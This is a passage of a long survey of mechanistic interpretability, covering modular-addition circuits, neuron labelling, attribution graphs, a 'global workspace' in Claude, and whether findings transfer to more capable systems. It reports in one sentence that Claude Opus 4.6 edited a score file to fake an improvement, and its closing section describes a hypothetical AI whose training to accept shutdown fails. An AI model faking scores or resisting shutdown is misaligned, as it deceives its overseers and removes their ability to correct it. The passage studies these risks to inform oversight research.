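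2. It combines the two angles *x* and *y* with the identities cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.
3. It scores each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the difference between the combined angle and the angle of *c*. The score is 1 if *c* is correct and lower otherwise.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and picks the highest total.

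Modulo 5, each number is 72° further round the circle than the last at frequency 1. To add 3 and 4, the network starts with 216° and 288°, which have cosines of −0.81 and 0.31 and sines of −0.59 and −0.95. The angle-addition identities give a cosine of (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81 and a sine of (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle for 2. At frequency 2, each number is 144° further round, and the same procedure gives a second set of scores.

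| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The cosines all reach their maximum together only at the right answer. This matters more with a larger modulus. Modulo 113, frequency 14 gives an answer that is wrong by 8 a score of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out.

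### Evidence from one network and its siblings

The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A formula based on these five accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. When the researchers replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas, accuracy didn't change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made performance much worse, while removing everything else improved it, reducing the loss by 70%.

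Nanda and colleagues also used the circuit to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it didn't do well on the other pairs until around pass 10,000. They tracked how well the network performed with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training pairs without them. By these measures, the circuit formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, when ordinary tests showed almost no progress. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

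This is a good example of something researchers could learn only by looking inside the network. But they still couldn't predict when the improvement would come. They also needed the finished network to choose the five frequencies, though they suggest a version of the measure that checks all 56.

Four more networks, which differed only in their random starting weights and training examples, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each (40, 44 and 53 in one network). Results were broadly similar for other prime moduli and for deeper networks. At this point, it seemed that the whole class used the same algorithm and only the frequencies varied.

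### A second way to add

Five months later, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described similar networks that seemed to add differently. The paper calls the algorithm above the Clock. The Clock's second step multiplies cosines and sines, which a transformer can do with attention. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer whose attention always weighted the two numbers equally, so it had no easy way to multiply. That network instead averaged the two points on the circle.

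Modulo 5, three pairs add up to 2. The average of the points for 0 and 2 is at 72°, 0.31 from the centre. The average for 1 and 1 is also at 72°, but on the circle itself, and the average for 3 and 4 is at 252°, 0.81 from the centre. All three averages are on one line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives 144°, the angle of 2. The network therefore only has to find which line an average is nearest to. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices, so the researchers named this algorithm the Pizza.

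Lines through the centre are hard to tell apart near the centre, so the Pizza should give the correct answer a lower score for 0 + 2 than for 1 + 1. The Clock should give it the same score for both. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with constant attention, which worked modulo 59, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for 75%.

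They then trained many networks with different amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as attention increased. Wider networks switched later. Nobody could have found this pattern by studying a single network. But only 34% of the one-layer networks that had learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work. Their test for a circle was strict, so some of these networks may have used slightly messy circles. Even so, many networks trained on the same sums did not use the Clock.

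### Two explanations of the same shuffles

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had meanwhile tried to generalise the Clock to all finite groups in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). A group is a set of things that can be combined by certain rules. For example, there are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another has the same effect as some third shuffle. They trained networks to predict the third shuffle from the first two.

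Chughtai and colleagues proposed that such a network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the result with every possible answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, which makes the Clock a special case. In their main network, two families of matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest didn't increase the loss. The proposal has the form of a law and relies on mathematics that existed long before neural networks. But different networks used different families of matrices and learned them in different orders. They concluded that universality holds only in its weak form, and that interpreting a single network isn't enough to understand others.

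Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same network design and came to "completely different conclusions". On their account, the neurons sort shuffles into sets, such as all the shuffles that put card 1 in position 5. The 25 combinations of card and position together identify any shuffle. Both teams supported their accounts with interventions, so passing such tests evidently doesn't rule out other explanations. Stander and colleagues write that even in a setting this simple, it is incredibly difficult to be confident of an interpretation.

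According to *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), both teams had correctly identified properties of individual neurons, but neither had a precise picture of how the neurons work together. The paper uses its own account to compute guaranteed accuracies for 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards. This took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The account didn't fit some of the networks, which limits its generality, but the researchers could tell which ones.

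### What the neurons add up to

The explanations of modular addition also had a gap in the middle. Researchers knew what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but they had confirmed the connection by trying every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how neurons that can only replace negative numbers with zero manage to double an angle, as the Pizza requires. If *s* is the angle of *a* + *b* and *t* is the angle of a possible answer, then

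∫ max(0, cos(*s*/2 + φ)) · cos(*t* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*s* − *t*)

where φ runs once round the circle. The right-hand side is the Clock's score, apart from the constant. Each neuron has its own value of φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. With enough neurons at fairly even spacing, the rectangles add up to nearly the right total.

Yip and colleagues used this account to write a compact proof that limits the error without trying every input. For the four frequencies in their main network, the proof's upper bounds on relative error range from 48% to 70%, while the measured errors were between 3% and 5%. They know that errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but not how to calculate the effect efficiently. They also trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the account requires.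 In another 27, fewer than ten neurons had frequencies that didn't match.

The main network averaged its inputs, as the Pizza does, but surprisingly the Clock formula fitted its final scores better (R² = 0.98, against 0.86). Most of its neurons carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which strengthened the right answer just when the two inputs were on opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues had noticed similar extra waves but thought they hardly affected the predictions.

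### One description for all the variants

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks do roughly the same thing. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a problem modulo 91, for example, into one modulo 7 and one modulo 13. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus can't be split this way, but the neurons at each frequency respond to numbers that are close together on their circle, and only the right answer is among those numbers at every frequency. They found this pattern in plain networks and transformers with one to four layers, for both prime and composite moduli.

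Their account makes a prediction that the Clock and the Pizza don't. Suppose a network uses *m* frequencies chosen at random for a modulus *n*. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δ*m* if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and 12 for a modulus of about a million. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Nanda and colleagues' networks, which used three to five frequencies, are also consistent with this.

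The one clear exception is networks with a single hidden layer that receive the numbers as bare labels and can't first learn where to place them. These networks learn every possible frequency, about *n*/2 of them. McCracken and colleagues can make such a network switch to a few frequencies by adding a layer or letting it learn the placement, but they don't know why this works. So their result, like Kepler's laws, describes a whole class accurately without fully explaining it.

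It is also general partly because it leaves out how the angles combine, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. Several of the same researchers returned to this difference in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They assume that the input to each first-layer neuron is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, with the two numbers playing symmetrical roles. They prove that the layer must then arrange the pairs in a filled disc, like the Pizza, or on the surface of a doughnut. The Clock's arrangement, with every pair on the edge of the circle, can't occur. Hundreds of trained networks matched the theory closely, and even a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues contained a disc.

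Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm. That seems right for the first layer, but Zhong and colleagues had also measured a real difference in the final scores, so whether the two count as the same depends on how detailed the comparison is. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the most famous circuit in this literature was partly misdescribed for almost three years, even though the description included a good formula for the scores and had passed demanding tests.

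*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also reports the waves in networks that read their inputs one at a time, and interventions confirmed that the networks depend on them. But the account may not extend far beyond addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some other modular operations have no known formula to look for, and that a measure that tracks learning well for addition isn't the best one for multiplication. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that their account covers every group, but their evidence comes from modular addition and shuffles, the groups with the least and the most structure.

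### Whether anyone could have derived it first

Mathematicians have known for two centuries how to break a repeating pattern into waves, and a theorist could have used this to design a network that does modular addition. Andrey Gromov published such a design in the same month as Nanda and colleagues' paper. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training won't necessarily find waves just because they can represent modular addition. The paper also notes that even later theories of training began by breaking the weights into waves, which assumes that waves are the right units.

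*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) starts from the task instead. The paper shows that a network that has learned that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* and that (*a* + *b*) + *c* = *a* + (*b* + *c*) must place the numbers on a closed curve that winds like a helix. This derivation doesn't require looking at a network, but it assumes that the numbers lie on a continuous loop, which is a large part of the conclusion.

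*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most impressive prediction. It shows that each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, which grow at different rates during training until one dominates. The dominant frequency is usually one that starts out strong and whose waves in the neuron's input and output weights are already well aligned, so someone could inspect an untrained network and forecast which frequency each neuron will learn. The proof covers only early training, with small starting weights and neurons that square their input, though the trained networks with ordinary neurons also ended up with one frequency per neuron.

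He and colleagues also derive the scores that such a network should give when it has neurons at every frequency. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the scores are proportional to 1.5 for the right answer, 2, to 0.25 for 1 and 3 (which are 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 modulo 5), and to −1 for 0 and 4. The theory also explains a strange result the researchers got when they replaced the function inside every neuron after training. The network still got every sum right if its neurons squared their input, but its accuracy fell to 4%, about chance, if they passed the input on unchanged.

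Such a forecast also depends on how developers train the network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that changing the learning rule led networks that add modulo 31 to rely on more frequencies.

The order of events supports the view that observation should come first. Researchers saw the waves in trained networks, then found variants, and then proved theorems that mostly assume neurons behave like waves. The theorems now support predictions about networks that nobody has examined, which is what defenders of careful description hoped for. However, this is only one case, and the mathematics it needed already existed.

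### By the standards of the theory-first groups

Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably welcome the forecast from starting weights, because it predicts, before training, what will form inside a network. They could also point out that addition modulo 113 takes one line of ordinary code, and that researchers needed about three years to get this far. In that time the researchers trained hundreds of networks and could check every answer. They corrected the Clock because later networks didn't fit it. Developers who had relied on it in a first critical try wouldn't have had later networks to learn from.

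The Alignment Research Center would ask whether the explanation gives better estimates than running the network. A guarantee of at most 48% error doesn't, since the real figure is 3%. An estimate that presumed the rectangles' errors were unrelated might do much better. By surprise accounting, choosing five frequencies out of 56 takes about 22 bits, far fewer than the 87,000 bits of surprise in 12,769 correct answers. But a full explanation would also have to account for why so many weights follow the waves so closely, and that would take far more bits. Nanda and colleagues describe their network as fully reverse engineered, although it has about 500 times as many parameters as the one in *AlgZoo* that the Center could not fully explain. The two groups evidently mean different things by understanding a network.

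Kosoy wants theorems about every system that meets certain assumptions. The recent results have that form, though they concern arithmetic instead of agents. The natural latents theorem also applies here but reveals little. If the data is split into question and answer, the sum is a natural latent, so any variable that accounts for the connection between them must contain the sum. This is close to saying that a network that answers correctly must represent the answer, and it doesn't indicate that the network would use circles or waves.

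The case does support Wentworth's view that researchers need the right units. Most progress came once researchers described these networks in terms of frequencies, which the mathematics of waves had already defined. The networks that learned shuffles were harder to explain because matrices and sets of shuffles were both established mathematical units, and each team found evidence for its own choice. Researchers don't yet have even one well-defined candidate unit for a concept such as deception.

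## How much of a large language model is explained

Researchers could check their account of how a network does modular addition against every possible sum. Nobody can check an account of a large language model against every possible input, so any estimate of how much has been explained depends on the measure used, such as the share of prompts whose answers researchers can trace, the share of the model's activity their features reproduce, or the share of neurons they can label. The same work can score high on one of these measures and very low on another.

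### One answer, traced

In 2025 Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled its capital. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports their attempt to find out which it did.

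The researchers first trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to stand in for the model's neurons. It uses the input to a layer of neurons to reproduce their output, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces the activity at a single point in the network. For each prompt, the researchers then drew an attribution graph, in which the active features are points and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another. Anything the features failed to reproduce appears in the graph as an error.

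In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital city. Together with the Texas features, these raise the score for "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that doesn't go through Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

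This is a real mechanism, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model. But they reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successes captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For example, the graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why information about Dallas moved to the end of the sentence. The researchers also chose the prompts themselves, and these were much shorter and simpler than most of the work people now give to AI models.

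Gaps in a graph also compound. If 90% of the input to each feature comes from other named features and 10% from errors, tracing an answer back through five steps accounts for about 59% of it (0.9⁵), and tracing it through ten steps accounts for about 35%. A model that reasons for thousands of words takes far more than ten steps.

### What the dictionaries missed

Earlier sparse autoencoders also made errors in reproducing a model's activity. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activity with the autoencoder's version, the model's predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The same year, Anthropic's sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variation in activity at one layer.

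Neither number measures what share of the model's behaviour the features explain. A feature that is active in one message in a million contributes almost nothing to an average, so a dictionary could omit it and still score well. Claflin complains in *Feature Integration Spaces* that even autoencoders with accurate reconstruction leave features with several meanings and cause strange errors in behaviour.

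### The return to neurons

Researchers had turned to these dictionaries because single neurons seemed uninterpretable. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project the same year found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project and had earlier worked with Olah on InceptionV1, argued in October 2026 that the field, himself included, had misread the evidence.

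Part of that evidence was the neuron that responds to both cat faces and cars. According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and cars share. Another part was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if stored there to be read out later, but Cammarata found that nothing in the network reads that combination. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%.

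The claim about language models rests on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. The audits treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent exceptions come from neurons whose job expanded to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it and on what they count as one thing.

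Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with more precise tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons and leaves the rest idle. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and then tested the descriptions:

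- Another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- They silenced a neuron and fed in activations guessed from its description instead. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such substitution could have repaired.
- They used descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

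The last result is the most impressive because it goes beyond the data the descriptions came from. Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters much more than the others, though some are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, interprets neurons with several meanings by looking at what they add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. In the cases sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to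 the fact.

Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on safety problems. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model about as well as trained methods did. Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study methods meant to make models forget dangerous information about hacking, and found that most of these methods seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This is a useful discovery about a mechanism that tests of the model's answers could easily have missed.

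Superposition may still matter elsewhere in these models. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that models squeeze extra features into the residual stream, which all the layers share, because space is much scarcer there. If so, researchers could label every neuron correctly and still have trouble reading the information that passes between them.

### Neurons per token

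Tigges and colleagues switched off weak activations in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
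| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number needed still rises because the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. Someone who spent one minute on each of 286,000 neurons would need more than six months of nonstop work to get through a single token. AI agents can read much faster, but they would still have to turn hundreds of thousands of facts into an account that someone could use.

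The low figure for Goodfire's own model also depends on how Tigges and colleagues counted. They left an always-on group of neurons out of the test. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens into the same group. This may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where routing depends less on what the token is.

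A small average rise in loss can also hide serious damage. If the loss is normally the same on every token, a 2.9% rise could mean that every prediction got slightly worse, or that the loss nearly quadrupled on one token in 100 and stayed the same on the rest. Those rare tokens might be the ones that determine whether the model lies.

### A label for every neuron

Several prominent researchers were unimpressed by Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update on the state of interpretability. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far, and said it is still unclear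 how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, though they seem to contradict each other. A neuron in a large model might read from 5,000 numbers and write to another 5,000, which takes at least 10,000 weights. A 20-word label can't specify all of them, so it may be true and still leave out most of what determines how strongly the neuron fires and what happens when it does. Hilton is presumably using a standard like the Alignment Research Center's, which requires an explanation to be precise enough to support good estimates of what the model will do.

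Features with similar labels can also play different roles. In May 2026, researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of features with similar descriptions. For the prompt "What is the color of a sapphire?", for example, three features all seemed to be about blue. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when the researchers intervened on it.

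Labelling errors matter more when a behaviour depends on many neurons. If 90% of labels are good enough, and a behaviour depends on 20 neurons chosen at random, the chance that all 20 labels are good enough is about 12%. The neurons in a real circuit aren't chosen at random, and one bad label may not matter much. But the neurons that are hardest to label could also be the ones with the most unusual functions.

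The 95% accuracy of Goodfire's descriptions is also less reassuring for rare events. Suppose a neuron fires on 10 passages in 10,000, and a judge using its description misclassifies 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. The judge will flag 9 or 10 of the real cases along with about 500 false ones. This wouldn't matter if the aim was to learn roughly what the neuron is for, but it would be a serious problem if the neuron was being used to detect deception.

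testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, congratulates Goodfire on the work but wants to know which texts the results came from, because a theory's value lies in what it predicts about unfamiliar situations. The suggested tests include nonsense text, attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, and patterns that it has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than someone could by simply reading the prompt. This is close to Yudkowsky's test of whether researchers can predict an AI in advance, and descriptions of neurons haven't yet passed it. Predicting when a neuron will fire is a step towards predicting what the model will do, but someone still has to work out how thousands of neurons combine.

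### A small workspace

Anthropic researchers have also made a claim about how a whole model is organised, which might be more useful to a theorist than another million labels. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises evidence that Claude models keep a small set of concepts available for many different tasks, while most of their processing does not use that set. The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Anthropic takes no position on whether Claude is conscious.

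The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains how the researchers looked for these concepts. They take the residual stream *h* at some layer and calculate how a small change to it would affect the model's final layer, at that token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*. The model already has a table *W* for turning its final activity into word scores, so they can calculate

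word scores = *W* · norm(*Jh*)

where "norm" rescales the numbers in the usual way for that model. The words with the highest scores are those that the activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging matters because it picks out what the model could say in many contexts and not just what it is about to say in this one. The researchers call the set of patterns they find this way the J-space.

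For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the J-space although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. This is much like the Texas step in the Dallas example. The researchers also replaced "France" with "China" in the same way for prompts about France's capital, language, continent and currency, and the model gave the right answer for China all four times. So the model used a shared representation of the country for all four tasks.

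According to Anthropic, the J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. In some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from or write to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones. When the researchers deleted the J-space's most active contents throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. Its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it became worse at summaries and rhyming poetry than a much smaller model.

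The researchers searched for patterns that the model can put into words, so it isn't surprising that the model can report them. The other properties are better evidence, because the search didn't require the same patterns to be used for reasoning or to have so many connections. The researchers also derived a prediction. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves in uninterrupted conversations. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations too, and deleting the new patterns from the J-space largely reversed the improvement.

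A theory-first researcher should find this more interesting than most interpretability results, because a general claim led to a new intervention that could have failed. But the claim is about where certain information goes, and it doesn't explain how the model got from webs to "spider" or how later layers turned "spider" into 8. The method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model. If a very capable AI had concepts that people have no words for, as Yudkowsky expects, the J-space as currently defined would leave them out.

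Some behaviour seems to bypass the J-space. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space, the model named the wrong language and chose Victor Hugo as a famous author, but it kept writing fluent Spanish. The information it used to write was evidently available elsewhere. The J-space has helped researchers catch misbehaviour. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file to fake an improvement, "manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it typed the numbers. But a model that deceived people as automatically as it writes Spanish might produce no such signal.

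### When several explanations fit

A more basic doubt about completeness is whether a behaviour has only one correct explanation. Suppose a tiny network computes XOR, which means it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. It first adds the inputs. Neuron 1 passes on the total. Neuron 2 subtracts 0.5 from the total and replaces a negative result with 0. The output is 3 times neuron 1 minus 4 times neuron 2.

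| Inputs that are on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One researcher might say that neuron 1 detects "at least one input is on", that neuron 2 detects "both are on", and that the output is "neuron 1 but not neuron 2". Another might swap the two descriptions and say "neuron 2 but not neuron 1". Both accounts fit every row if each researcher can choose the activation level that counts as a detection. An intervention can decide between them here. If someone copies neuron 1's value of 2 into a run with one input on, the output rises to 4 and the network's answer is still "yes", which only the first account predicts.

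Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that interventions don't always narrow the possible explanations of a network to one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then listed every possible circuit within it. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had an average of about 536 valid interpretations, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started with two different algorithms for XOR and looked for them in the network. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network's activity, including at least one for each algorithm, and all 159 passed every intervention perfectly.

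The problem got worse with size. Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers couldn't list every circuit in a larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

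The problem may be less severe in language models, which are far larger than these networks and have to use their capacity for a huge number of tasks. Many of the explanations are presumably also very similar to each other. Méloux and colleagues accept that the results might not carry over, but think anyone who believes the problem disappears at larger scales should show why. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit solves it, because rejecting a completely different explanation for having one more neuron seems arbitrary.

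Interpretability researchers have a pragmatic answer, which came up in an earlier dispute about a method for matching algorithms to networks. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied in part that the method's explanations still let people predict and control the model. If someone wants only prediction and control, it may not matter that other explanations would do equally well.

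This works as long as the explanations lead to the same predictions about the cases that matter. For the chatbot, "C detects French" and "C computes AND" led to the same predictions about every question but different ones about statements. Several accounts of a language model might similarly fit all its behaviour in tests but lead to different predictions about what it would do with a real opportunity to deceive. Researchers would then need to know which account is right, and they may not be able to tell using the usual criteria.

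Those criteria can even be met when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the neuroscientists had deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and some that rely on interventions, have likewise produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives. For a language model, one alternative is that the same method would produce an equally convincing explanation of an untrained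 network.

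## Whether findings carry over to more capable systems

Developers will soon replace today's language models, so even a correct explanation of one is useful to theory-first researchers only if enough of it will still be true of a far more capable successor. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) gives the best-known reasons to doubt that it will.

### The sharp left turn

Applied to interpretability, the worry has five steps:

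1. Researchers work out how a network represents things and how it produces some desirable behaviour, such as letting its operators shut it down.
2. A more capable system may use different concepts, so the features they found may be missing or matter less.
3. It may also change how it thinks. A habit from training can lose its influence once the system can reason about what the habit costs it.
4. It will have options that no earlier system had, and nobody will have seen what its mechanisms do when those options exist.
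5. So someone has to explain why the earlier findings should still hold.

Soares uses an imaginary company to illustrate the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities carry over to new fields but its good behaviour doesn't. The company's AIs pass every test. They pursue goals that the operators describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. Then one of them becomes able to master physics and bioengineering. Its training not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely still works, because accurate thinking is useful everywhere. Its training to accept shutdown fails, because shutdown would interfere with almost any goal it might have.

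An interpretability researcher at this company might have correctly traced, in every detail, how the earlier AIs recognised an operator and stopped. The stronger AI could even contain the same circuit, but it might now weigh the circuit's output against other considerations.

Soares's main evidence is human evolution, which is a single case, and developers can foresee problems that natural selection couldn't. A later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, also presents the opposite argument, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise the AI, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Soares says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AIs that pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. He doesn't say which levels, so it is hard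 to know whether any result so far should count.

### What separately trained networks share

If universality is true, a finding about one network is evidence about others. The evidence for universality from networks that learned modular addition is mixed, but there is some further support from language models.

What counts as the same circuit in two different models is unclear. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the two circuits might do the same job, form at the same time in training, lie at a similar depth, connect to similar parts, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights. A claim can carry over in one of these respects but not the others. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of code models, likewise replaces the usual yes-or-no question about universality with several questions that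 have different answers.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that are active on the same tokens in different models. They ran 100 million tokens through each of five models that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a neuron as universal if its best matches in the other models correlated with it much more strongly than random mixtures of neurons did. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this criterion, compared with 4.16% in GPT2-small.

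The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. One is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma, and another makes the model less likely to write a year. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that more than 80% of such neurons stayed universal at later stages of training, and that removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse. But Gurnee and colleagues had deliberately chosen the most favourable conditions by comparing models with the same design and training data, and a more capable successor would differ in both.

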